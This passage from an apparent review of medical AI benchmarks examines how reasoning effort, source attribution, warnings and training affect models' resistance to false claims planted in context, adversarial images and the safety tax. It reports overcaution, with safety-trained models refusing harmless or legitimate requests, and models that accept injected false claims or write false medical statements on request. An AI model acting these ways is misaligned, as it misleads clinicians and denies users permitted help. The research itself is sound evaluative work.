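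A model that reasons more may get harder questions right, and those answers may be easier to overturn. This effect is too small to explain the rise in Flash-Lite's attack success rate. At minimal effort, the false sentences overturned about 26.6 correct answers per 100 questions. If Flash-Lite still got the same questions right at medium effort, plus 6.6 new ones, and the false sentences overturned all the new answers as well as the original 26.6, the rate would be 33.2 out of 77.6, or 43%. The actual rate was 54.0%. On the assumption that it still got the same questions right, the false sentences must have overturned some answers at medium effort that they had not overturned at minimal effort.

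The four pairs cover different ranges of reasoning effort. Only GPT-5.4 ran with no reasoning, while Claude went from low to medium and Gemini 3.1 Pro from low to high. Flash-Lite may have changed the most because its reasoning grew the most, but we can't tell from the names of the settings how much text each one produces.

These results partly support both expectations about reasoning. Some models may have used the extra text to check the false claim, and others to justify it. The results split by developer, which suggests that training determines how a model uses its reasoning, but four models from three companies are too few to be sure.

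### The source of the claim

The source of a false claim mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. The table gives Type 1 attack success rates, with the lower effort setting first.

| Model | No source | Patient | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.4% → 55.1% | 10.3% → 6.0% | 54.1% → 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5% → 58.2% | 15.3% → 12.1% | 55.2% → 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% → 84.6% | 13.6% → 13.9% | 91.5% → 94.1% |
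| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.7% → 67.7% | 14.2% → 14.0% | 55.2% → 78.8% |
| Average of all 11 configurations | 65.2% | 18.5% | 69.5% |

On average, citing an authority added only about four points to the effect of a plain statement. The large gap is between patients' claims and everything else, perhaps partly because of the wording. A model can accept the sentence "The patient believes this is herpes" and keep its answer, because the sentence can be true even when the patient is wrong. A flat statement that the problem is herpes contradicts the right answer, so the model has to reject one of them.

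Zhou and colleagues checked whether the pattern depended on which questions were paired with which source. They rotated the sources on 600 questions, so that a claim originally attributed to a patient was now attributed to an authority, and so on. The gap remained. For Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort, the rotated claims succeeded 15.7% of the time when attributed to patients and 87.8% when attributed to an authority.

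For GPT-5.4 and Claude, more reasoning effort helped only when the claim had a named source, perhaps because the source can be questioned. Against claims without one, their attack success rates each rose by 1.7 points, which could be chance. For Flash-Lite, the whole increase came from authority claims and claims with no source. A test using only patients' opinions would have shown no effect of extra reasoning on Flash-Lite's resistance.

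The effect of more reasoning effort also depended on the kind of claim. In GPT-5.4 and Claude, more effort lowered the success rate of reinterpreted findings and reversed relationships by about 4 or 5 points, but that of invented thresholds by less than 1 point. A model can check a reinterpreted finding against the rest of the case, but nothing in the case shows that a threshold is invented. This comparison is less reliable than the one between sources, because different kinds of claim appear in different types of question. Invented exceptions, for instance, appear only in questions about treatment.

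Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials in which a user made a false medical claim to one of five open models. When the user disputed a correct answer, the odds of the model giving in were 2.62 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson.

Invented sources raised the rate of giving in from 1.99% to 3.08% when the claim was in the user's first message, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when the user made the claim after the model had answered. MedMisBench tests only claims in the first message. Ping and colleagues also found more variation between questions than between models, so differences in the questions may help to explain why their rates are so far below MedMisBench's 51.5%. Their questions came from US government health websites and had no answer options.

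### A claim for every option

In Type 2, where every option has a supporting sentence and only one sentence is true, the average attack success rate drops to 18.7%. Average accuracy is 70.5%, almost the same as without any added text, because the true sentence corrected some wrong answers while the false ones made some right answers wrong. On MedXpertQA, average accuracy rose from 48.7% to 56.3%, even though 25.5% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

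Higher effort made little difference to the Gemini models here. Flash-Lite's attack success rate was 18.9% at minimal effort and 19.2% at medium, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 6.9% to 8.0%. GPT-5.4's fell from 8.0% to 4.2%, and Claude's fell from 9.4% to 6.1%. Extra reasoning therefore made Flash-Lite more likely to accept a claim that nothing contradicted, but not noticeably worse at choosing between competing claims. The first situation resembles a patient record with one wrong discharge note, and the second resembles search results that disagree.

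Type 2 may also be easier than real disagreement between sources. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the false sentences for a question with the same kind of error, so the true sentence may stand out because it lacks that error.

### Problems with the test itself

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false claims, and the two models that became easier to mislead with more effort were also Gemini models. Models may be more easily misled by text from their own family. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new false claims for 600 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate was 63.8% with the original claims and 63.0% with the new ones, so its high rate does not depend on Gemini's writing. Claude's rose from 35.0% to 40.6%. However, the team tested the two commercial models only at their higher effort settings and did not test Flash-Lite. The results therefore don't directly show that the increase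 with effort would also occur with claims written by another model.

Some of the claims were also less clearly false than intended. A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries reviewed 89 items. They judged the original answer still the best in 75 (84.3%) and the added sentence clearly false in 65 (73.0%). A model that changes its answer on the other items may be right to do so.

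This could inflate the attack success rates considerably. If 15.7% of all items had this flaw and models changed their answer on every one, GPT-5.4's rate at medium effort would fall from 36.1% to about 24% on the sound items. The flaw is much less likely to explain the difference between effort settings, because both settings used the same items. It could account for most of Flash-Lite's 16.5-point increase only if the model kept its answer on nearly all the flawed items at minimal effort and changed it on nearly all of them at medium effort. GPT-5.4 and Claude showed no such change.

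Results also vary from run to run. On the same 600 questions and claims, Claude's attack success rate was 35.0% in the check on the writer and 39.0% in the no-warning condition of a separate test of a warning prompt. That four-point gap is larger than the 2.7-point difference between Claude's two effort settings. Random variation should mostly average out over the full benchmark, which is 18 times as large, but the effect of any change a company made to its model between runs would not. The small differences for Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore less certain than the large one for Flash-Lite.

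### Why correlations between models mislead

Across all 11 configurations, more accurate models tended to be harder to mislead, with a correlation of about −0.38 between clean accuracy and Type 1 attack success. The relationship reverses among the eight commercial configurations (about +0.67) because the three excluded open models were less accurate than all the commercial ones and among the easiest to mislead. Also removing both settings of Gemini 3.1 Pro leaves six configurations, with a correlation of 0.06.

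None of these correlations reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-5.4 and Claude gained 5 or 6 points of accuracy from more effort with no loss of resistance, so the +0.67 does not mean that every gain in accuracy comes with a loss of resistance. The correlation between accuracy and safety in MedOmni-45° could be misread in the same way.

### How harmful the wrong answers were

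The clinical panel also rated model responses to the 89 items. The responses came from GPT-5.4 and Claude at medium effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. In 34 cases (38.2%), the model gave a wrong answer that relied on the false claim and could have led to serious harm. In another 41, the answer was wrong but the potential harm was low or moderate. Only 5 responses gave the right answer and rejected the claim.

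Of the 89 responses, 75 were wrong, a much higher proportion than the models' attack success rates would produce. The sample must therefore consist mainly of successful attacks, so the 38.2% doesn't estimate how often these models give dangerous answers. A more useful figure is 45%, the share of wrong answers (34 of 75) that had the potential for serious harm.

Even that figure depends on how the study combined the ratings. Two reviewers rated 64 of the cases and gave the same harm score in 62.5% of them. Where they disagreed, Zhou and colleagues used the more cautious judgement. Counting only the cases that both reviewers placed in the worst category reduces the 38.2% to 20.2%. However, the proportion of worst-case responses was higher, at 44.6%, among the 65 items with a clearly false claim, so ambiguous items did not create the result.

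The panel saw no responses from the lower-effort settings, so its ratings cannot show whether extra reasoning makes the errors more or less dangerous.

### Warnings, web search and double-checking

A simple warning reduced attack success more than extra reasoning did, though many attacks still succeeded. The team told three models that the added context might be false, outdated or irrelevant, and that they should ignore it if it conflicted with the case or with accepted medical knowledge. On 600 questions, the attack success rate fell from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude and from 67.5% to 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B.

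Warnings can also lead models to flag sound information as false. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu et al., 2026) tested models on cancer patients' questions that contained false assumptions. Warning prompts refined by an automatic method raised accuracy to 80%. But with those prompts the models also reported false assumptions in 41% of questions that physicians had confirmed contained none, and their scores on other medical benchmarks fell by a relative 10%. MedMisBench has no condition with a true statement on its own, so it could not detect this effect. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), which reuses 8,627 of the benchmark's questions, adds such a condition.

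Web search produced the largest improvement, but on very few questions. Zhou and colleagues gave the two Gemini models a search tool for the 93 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 27 correctly before the attack, and the false claim overturned 22 of those answers. With search, it answered 31 correctly, and the claim overturned 5. For Flash-Lite, the claim overturned 18 of 23 correct answers without search and 11 of 27 with it. These questions are public, so a search might sometimes find the published answer as well as medical evidence.

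Putting a verified correct answer in the model's instructions also helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. When Ping and colleagues did this, the rate of giving in to a false claim in the first message fell from 3.73% to 1.34%. The rate of giving in after a challenge to an earlier answer fell less, from 7.80% to 6.30%.

Telling a model to double-check has less consistent effects. Jeong, Kim, Park and Lee tested this in MISP-Bench, a 2026 preprint. According to a summary in Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026), they gave ten open models 1,430 medical questions and 294 mathematics problems. The user supplied a wrong answer, a faulty argument for it, or both. Telling the models to verify the reasoning before answering helped some, made no difference to others and made four of the ten worse.

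Yesil Science links the harm to weak reasoning ability rather than model size, suggesting that a weak reasoner uses the extra steps to justify the user's mistake. That could apply to Flash-Lite, the lighter of the two Gemini models. The explanation fits Gemini 3.1 Pro poorly, because that model had the highest clean accuracy in MedMisBench and still became easier to mislead at higher reasoning effort.

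MISP-Bench also found that models adopted the user's wrong answer 78% of the time when it was a common mistake, but 39% of the time when it was less plausible. MedMisBench samples each question's wrong answer from all the incorrect options, so common mistakes may be more damaging than its averages suggest.

Two studies of medical images also suggest that checking has limits. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models that checked their own answers to questions about images corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their wrong answers, depending on the dataset, and approved most of the rest. When a model solved a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it usually made the same mistake. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), an instruction to check automated findings against the image reduced one model's acceptance of falsified findings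 from 83.3% to 50.0%. The sample was so small that none of the study's improvements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Should a model follow the evidence it receives?

A clinical tool is supposed to use the documents a hospital gives it, so changing an answer in response to a guideline is not always a failure. Some of the authority claims in MedMisBench are hard to refute from general medical knowledge. One is that a hospital's protocol for low blood oxygen requires inhaled nitric oxide below a certain reading. A real hospital could have such a protocol and might want the model to follow it, so the 69.5% success rate for authority claims may include some desirable behaviour. This explanation does not apply to claims with no source, which succeeded almost as often.

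*Faithfulness vs. Safety*, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, tests the objection with evidence that no clinician should accept. Its dataset, MedCounterFact, is built from 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, and the clinical trials needed to answer them. The researchers replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. They gave the resulting 809 questions to nine models, which could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

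Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they mostly answered as if the altered treatments were real, and responded in much the same way whether those treatments were poisons or made-up words. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little, and no model given it chose "uncertain" 13 or more percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

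Reasoning made little difference. The nine models included ordinary and reasoning versions of the same small model, OLMo-3-7B. According to *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, the reasoning version was slightly more inclined towards "uncertain" but still favoured a definite answer. Models with reasoning training were not generally more sensitive to the false evidence, and neither was HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, which also had medical training. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no meaningful difference either.

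The paper does not argue that models should always reject strange evidence, and it does not settle when they should. A question that begins "Given these studies" does ask what the studies found. But a model can report a result and also warn that the treatment is a poison, and the models rarely expressed such doubts. MedMisBench scores only the option chosen, so a model that follows a false protocol while telling the doctor to check it gets the same score as one that follows it without comment.

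### Newer models

Tests of models released since mid-2026 have measured accuracy or resistance, but none has yet compared both at two effort settings. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested several recent models with reasoning off and on. On 200 questions from CMB, a Chinese medical exam benchmark, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B from 72.5% to 87.0% and that of DeepSeek V4-Flash from 82.0% to 90.5%. Reasoning also made Qwen3.8-27B about 30 times slower. The questions contained no misleading cue, so these gains correspond only to the clean accuracy column in MedMisBench.

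*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured how well nine models resisted a patient's wrong diagnosis, but did not compare effort settings. A simulated patient described a case, then insisted on the wrong diagnosis over three more messages. When that diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When it was an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, while the older Gemma-3-27B accepted it half the time.

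A model could also go wrong without adopting the patient's diagnosis. When the patient's diagnosis was close to the right one, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to one the patient had not suggested. Manoranjan and colleagues attribute most of these changes to the pushback, because the patient had added no new clinical information.

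## Models before and after extra training

Comparing a model before and after extra training can test more directly than MedMisBench whether training determines how the model uses its reasoning. Such comparisons can also test whether training a model to resist misleading text or refuse bad requests makes it less accurate. They need careful reading because one round of training often changes several things at once.

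### Starting a medical model on the wrong answer

Thapa and colleagues made the most detailed comparison on medical questions. They trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and tested them on the 11 benchmarks whose questions they had sorted into knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy. One knowledge-heavy question asks which test on a corneal scraping confirms rabies. A reasoning-heavy one describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor and has contracted pupils and wheezing. It asks for the best treatment, so the model first has to infer the cause, probably pesticide poisoning.

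The share of reasoning-heavy questions varies greatly by dataset. The classifier labeled 65.4% of MedQA's test questions reasoning-heavy, but only 8.5% of MedMCQA's. MedMCQA supplies a third of all the questions, which pulls the overall share down to 32.8%. Reasoning-heavy questions also tend to be long. A simple model given only a question's word count matched the expert labels 72% of the time, against 81% for the classifier, so the split partly reflects question length.

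To test whether models recover from errors, Thapa and colleagues wrote the start of the model's response, in which it named a wrong option, expressed doubt and said it would reconsider. The model then continued from there. The researchers tested each model with three such openings and averaged the results. The openings present the wrong answer as the model's own first thought and prompt the model to correct it. MedMisBench's false claims give a clinical reason for the wrong answer and express no doubt, so they are probably harder to resist.

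The results give the relative fall in accuracy, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as 20%. In the notation used earlier, with clean accuracy *c*, attack success rate *s* and a share *r* of wrong answers rescued,

relative fall = *s* − *r*(1 − *c*) ÷ *c*.

The relative fall is never larger than the attack success rate, and it can be zero even when many answers change, if as many improve as get worse. OpenAI's o4-mini, for instance, scored 74.4% normally and 74.3% after a wrong start, but it may still have changed some answers.

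The table shows how different kinds of training affected the small Llama model. MedReason, medical-o1 and m23k are sets of medical questions with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o generated the reasoning in the first two, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the much longer reasoning in m23k.

| Training added to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a wrong start | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
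| None | 44.4% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| MedReason examples | 50.4% | 24.4% | 51.6% |
| medical-o1 examples | 51.9% | 32.6% | 37.2% |
| m23k examples | 56.1% | 45.3% | 19.3% |
| m23k, plus examples for 7,627 hard questions | 56.8% | 41.5% | 26.8% |
| m23k, then reinforcement learning on the hard questions | 58.8% | 47.2% | 19.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only, on both sets | 54.3% | 37.3% | 31.4% |
| m23k with recovery traces | 56.6% | 53.8% | 4.9% |
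| BioMed-R1-8B (recovery traces, then reinforcement learning) | 58.6% | 56.4% | 3.8% |

Training on examples of reasoning could make the model either easier or harder to mislead. MedReason raised clean accuracy by 6 points but lowered accuracy after a wrong start by 5, while m23k raised both by at least 12. The clean gains look smaller against a fairer baseline, the original model prompted to think step by step. It reached 51.6%, which only m23k clearly beat.

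Thapa and colleagues also trained on the questions and answers alone, which shows how much of the gain came from the reasoning traces. With m23k, clean accuracy without the traces was 47.8%, more than 8 points lower than with them. With MedReason, leaving out the traces raised the score slightly, from 50.4% to 51.6%. Training a model on reasoning improves its medical accuracy only if the reasoning is good enough, and some of the benefit credited to reasoning comes from practising on more exam questions.

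Thapa and colleagues also report that wrong starts lower accuracy more on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones. For most models this is true of the relative drop, partly because accuracy on reasoning-heavy questions is lower to begin with. The m23k model lost 24.0% of its accuracy on reasoning-heavy questions and 17.5% on knowledge-heavy ones, but the losses were almost equal in percentage points, at 11.3 and 10.6.

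### Examples or rewards

Thapa and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes models better at recovering from a wrong start than supervised training on worked examples does. One piece of evidence is that a wrong start lowered HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's accuracy by 37.2% in the version with only supervised training and by 14.6% in the version that also had reinforcement learning. However, Thapa and colleagues trained the supervised version themselves, while the other version has the same scores as the publicly released model, so the two may differ in more than the reinforcement learning.

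The 7,627 hard questions provide a better comparison because both methods used the same ones. Adding them as worked examples raised clean accuracy by less than a point and lowered accuracy after a wrong start by almost 4 points. Reinforcement learning on them raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points and accuracy after a wrong start by 1.9, and the relative drop between the two stayed just under 20%. Reinforcement learning therefore made this model more accurate without making it easier to mislead. That is useful, but it does not establish the stronger claim that reinforcement learning teaches recovery. Without any worked examples first, reinforcement learning left the model almost as easy to mislead as the untrained one.

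### Practice at recovering from error

The large improvement came from training the model to recover from mistakes. In a quarter of the m23k examples, Thapa and colleagues put a wrong first guess before the correct reasoning. The relative fall in accuracy shrank from 19.3% to 4.9%, and from 20.2% to 5.0% in a Qwen model of similar size. Clean accuracy did not drop in either model.

The loss of accuracy from recovery traces also stayed negligible after reinforcement learning. BioMed-R1-8B, which was trained on them, scored 58.6%, compared with 58.8% for the version without them. After a wrong start, BioMed-R1-8B scored 9 points higher. This is good evidence that a model can become harder to mislead with almost no loss of accuracy, at least on this test.

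Some of the wrong openings used in training nearly match those in the test word for word. Because the openings always name a wrong option, the model could have learned to rule out whatever answer follows "I think the answer is". That shortcut would raise the test score but make the model reject correct first guesses. A test that sometimes began with the correct answer would distinguish this shortcut from real checking. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only a narrow class of prompts, and they did not test false guidelines or invented patient details.

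### Altered medical images

A model can also be trained to resist altered images. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that handles both images and text, on roughly 71,000 questions about medical images, including X-rays, MRI scans and photographs of skin. One version answers directly, while the other writes out its reasoning first and had an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the quality of that reasoning. The team then tested both on images with small changes calculated to make the model fail.

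| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Direct answer, ordinary training | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Reasoning, ordinary training | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Direct answer, adversarial training | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Reasoning, adversarial training | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Ordinary fine-tuning greatly improved the model's accuracy on normal images but made it far more fragile on altered ones. The model without fine-tuning has whole-number scores for each type of image, which suggests it was tested on a smaller sample, but sampling error could not explain a gap of more than 30 points. Reasoning did not protect the model here, since the versions with and without it both fell to about 25%.

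Adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data, raised accuracy on altered images by 56 points for the direct version and 59 for the reasoning version. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 3 points for both. The reasoning version was slightly less accurate than the direct version on ordinary images but about 2 points more accurate on altered ones. Pramana and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning improves robustness.

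The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because the reasoning version went through two stages of adversarial training and the direct version through only one. The extra training could explain the 2-point lead. Giving a direct-answer model the same second stage would have shown whether it did. The test also used the same kind of alteration as the training. The article reports only one trained model of each type, so another training run might reverse such a small gap.

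Altered images also differ from misleading text because changed pixels contain no claim that a model could compare with the patient's findings, so checking an argument does little to guard against them.

### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built its chat model V3 and its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained model, so comparing them avoids the differences in size and original training data that complicate the comparisons in MedOmni-45°. The two still differ in more than reasoning training, because DeepSeek trained each separately in conversation and safety.

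*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 patient records from ten Chinese hospitals to compare models before and after extra training. The researchers collected the models' answers in February and March 2025 and published the study in November 2026. For 47 of the patients, each model read the admission note and gave a diagnosis. Physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which model had written them, and gave full marks only to those that were complete and correct.

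DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 earned full marks for 30 of the 47 patients (64%), and its non-reasoning model V3 earned them for 28 (60%). The study found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy among its seven models, and with so few patients, each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reasoning did not consistently help OpenAI's models either. In Microsoft's Copilot, the reasoning version of GPT-4o diagnosed 30 patients correctly, compared with 21 for the ordinary version, but in ChatGPT, the reasoning model o3-mini diagnosed 26 correctly, compared with 25 for GPT-4o.

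The reasoning models did better at answering questions about discharge summaries, such as what treatment a patient had received or whether the record contained an error. R1 got 545 of 600 right (90.8%), significantly more than GPT-4o. R1 and GPT-4o come from different companies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Yang and colleagues then asked the models to write false medical statements supported by references. V3 eventually produced all 50 and R1 produced 49. On the first, plain request, V3 complied 14 times and R1 12 times. The final counts are too close to the maximum, and the first-request counts too close to each other, to show that reasoning training made DeepSeek's model safer or less safe. The Copilot version of GPT-4o with reasoning refused 15 of the 50 requests, the most of any model, but Copilot seems to have safeguards of its own. Some of the 50 requests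 were for disputed claims that a model could reasonably argue, such as that coffee is bad for the heart.

Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning can lead a model either to check a claim or to justify it, two possibilities that earlier studies also raised. When asked to support the claim that hard water causes kidney stones, R1 answered that calcium in the diet does not typically increase the risk, while V3 supported the claim. On coffee, V3 answered that moderate drinking is safe for most people, while R1 argued against it in detail. Two selected examples can't show which effect is more common.

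### Refusing illogical drug requests

Someone can also ask for false information without realising it. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose 50 drugs with both a brand name and a generic name. They asked five chat models to write a letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, and earlier work by the same group had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly.

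GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter every time, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models wrote it 47 times out of 50. The larger Llama 3 model refused most often, but in fewer than half of cases. The models had the knowledge needed to avoid the error but did not use it, so a higher exam score alone would not have prevented it.

Changing the prompt helped. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse and should first recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and correctly explained why in 47 of 50 cases. The smaller Llama also refused more often, but usually without identifying the flaw.

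The team then trained GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama on 300 examples of good refusals. On cancer drugs that were not in the training set, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100, and Llama's from 30 to 99. GPT-4o-mini explained the flaw correctly in 79 cases and Llama in 70. The training also carried over to requests that treated a writer and their pen name as different people, or two names for the same place as different places.

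In this experiment, fine-tuning improved the models' refusals with almost no loss of accuracy on ten benchmarks, including all three steps of the United States medical licensing exam.

The extra training made the models somewhat less useful. Chen and colleagues also gave the trained models 20 reasonable requests, including ten based on real drug recalls. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama only 12, and both refused more often than before training. They describe this as a successful balance because the models explained that the request might be unrealistic, but a clinic that needed a letter about a real recall might disagree. Multiple-choice exams can't detect this loss, since every question has an answer to select and none gives the model a reason to refuse.

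None of the five models had reasoning training, so the study does not show whether a reasoning model would lose accuracy if trained the same way.

### The safety tax

Research outside medicine has examined that question under the name "safety tax", the general ability a model loses when developers train it to be safer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model through two stages of training. The first was the reasoning training that produced s1.1-32B, a relative of the s1 model described earlier. In the second, they trained s1.1 on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They measured the model's accuracy on mathematics and science questions and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 other requests.

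| Stage | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on brief refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on longer safety reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The model refused fewer harmful requests after it was trained to reason, and further training to restore refusals reduced its accuracy. Training on brief refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than before it learned to reason. Training on longer examples lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Two other reasoning models built on the same chat model also gave harmful answers more often than it did, although the rate for one rose only to 29.5%. Some of the answers counted as harmful were mild, since one of the requests was for a Spanish swear word.

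Models can lose their tendency to refuse unsafe requests even when their training data is harmless. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models whose own reasoning led them to unsafe answers after training on harmless reasoning problems, and reports that a small amount of safety reasoning data largely corrected this while preserving their reasoning ability.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why safety training lowers accuracy. Developers usually take safety examples from another model, so the training also pushes the model towards an unfamiliar way of writing. The team tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. Training on three existing sets of safety examples cut its average accuracy from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%. When the model first rewrote the examples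 in its own words, safety was nearly the same and accuracy was between 42.3% and 48.7%, still at least 9 points lower than before safety training.

The same tests leave it unclear whether reasoning training made the model more capable overall. Its score rose from 19.2% to 81.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems but fell from 57.4% to 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 14 subjects. Xie and colleagues capped responses at 5,000 tokens, so unfinished answers may explain some of that fall, as may also have happened in MedOmni-45°. Medical exams are more like MMLU-Pro than mathematics competitions, so the size of the tax in these studies is a poor guide to its size in medicine.

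### Can training avoid the tax?

The strongest evidence that developers can avoid the tax comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. They trained models on safety and reasoning problems together and removed conflicts between the two at every step. Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. Let *u* be the direction that improves safety and *v* the one that improves reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their product *u*·*v* is negative, the method replaces *u* with

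*u* − (*u*·*v* ÷ |*v*|²)*v*.

The correction subtracts the part of the safety update *u* that works against the reasoning direction *v*. For example, if *v* is (1, 0) and *u* is (−1, 2), the corrected update is (0, 2). This prevents a loss of reasoning ability only to a first approximation, so small losses can still accumulate over many steps.

For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while general ability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. A 14-billion-parameter model became safer without losing general ability. The smaller model lost more on one coding test, where its score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Its average loss of less than a point is still much smaller than the 31 points that s1.1 lost after training on brief refusals.

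Needless refusals accounted for much of the remaining downside. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused 4.7% of harmless prompts that merely looked suspicious, but it refused 47.7% after the safety training. Sun and colleagues reduced this to 22.3% by adding harmless examples to the training, with a small loss of safety. The 92.8% headline score appears to belong to the version trained without those examples, because the results on the shared safety tests match that version's. The safety and ability scores alone don't show that this version refused almost half of these harmless prompts.

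In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two other kinds of safety training also increased needless refusals, from 1.6% to 36.4% and 41.2% in the same 7-billion-parameter model. *AdvChain* (2025) had more success training models on examples in which the reasoning goes wrong and is then corrected, much like the recovery traces in BioMed-R1. Its models refused fewer harmless prompts than conventionally trained ones, and their mathematics and coding scores changed by at most about 2 points.

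*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the remedies available at the time reduced the tax but did not quite eliminate it. Newer results support a similar view, though the remaining tax may appear as refusals rather than wrong answers. Nearly all of this work measures whether models refuse harmful requests and does not test whether they keep a correct diagnosis when someone suggests a wrong one.

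### Reasoning over written safety rules

A different approach trains models to reason about safety. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the company's o-series reasoning models the text of its safety rules and training them to work through the relevant ones before answering. In a common version of the method, a strong reasoning model receives a request with the rules that apply, then writes out its reasoning and a response. Developers discard the poor responses, remove the rules from the prompts and train another model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them.

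Training a model to reason over rules seems to reduce its accuracy less than training it to refuse outright. Xie and colleagues tested three sets of training examples, one of which, STAR-1, teaches reasoning over rules. The 7-billion-parameter s1.1 had an accuracy of 40.7% after training on STAR-1, compared with 18.5% after training on brief refusals. After either training, the model refused almost all harmful requests.

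Safety training can make a model too cautious. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained on STAR-1 that refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". A model using the paper's alternative method, which judges the user's intent without consulting outside rules, answered helpfully. This matters in medicine, where ordinary questions mention overdoses, poisons and opioids.

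The rules also may not fully replace a model's earlier behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models as teachers for six chat models. The chat models learned to write safety reasoning but sometimes still gave unsafe answers, which were more similar to the original model's output than the safe answers were. Across eight sampled responses to each harmful request, many requests that had received an unsafe answer on a single try received a safe one more than half the time.

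As with MedReason and m23k, the effect of training a model to reason depended heavily on the source of the reasoning. The quality of the teacher model also affected general ability. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half of its score on general tests after learning from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

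## Altered questions, patient records and clinicians' ratings

A model that scores 95% on MedQA may have worked through each case, or it may have recognised familiar kinds of question and picked the options that usually go with them. Clean accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two, so a higher exam score is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model better at medicine. Researchers have looked for stronger evidence by altering exam questions, using real patient records and asking doctors to rate free-text advice. In most of these tests, nobody suggests a wrong answer to the model, so they mainly measure the accuracy side of the supposed trade-off.

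### Removing the familiar answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". Their test set contains the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. In one question, where the original answer was "Reassurance", a model that reasons that the patient needs only reassurance should choose "None of the other answers", while a model that relies on the usual pairing of question and answer is more likely to pick another option.

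The two reasoning models lost less accuracy than the four chat models. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, while the chat models fell by 26 to 38 points. Llama-3.3-70B did worst, ending at 42.6%. The falls for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are matched to different models in the article's text and table, but all three are within the chat models' range.

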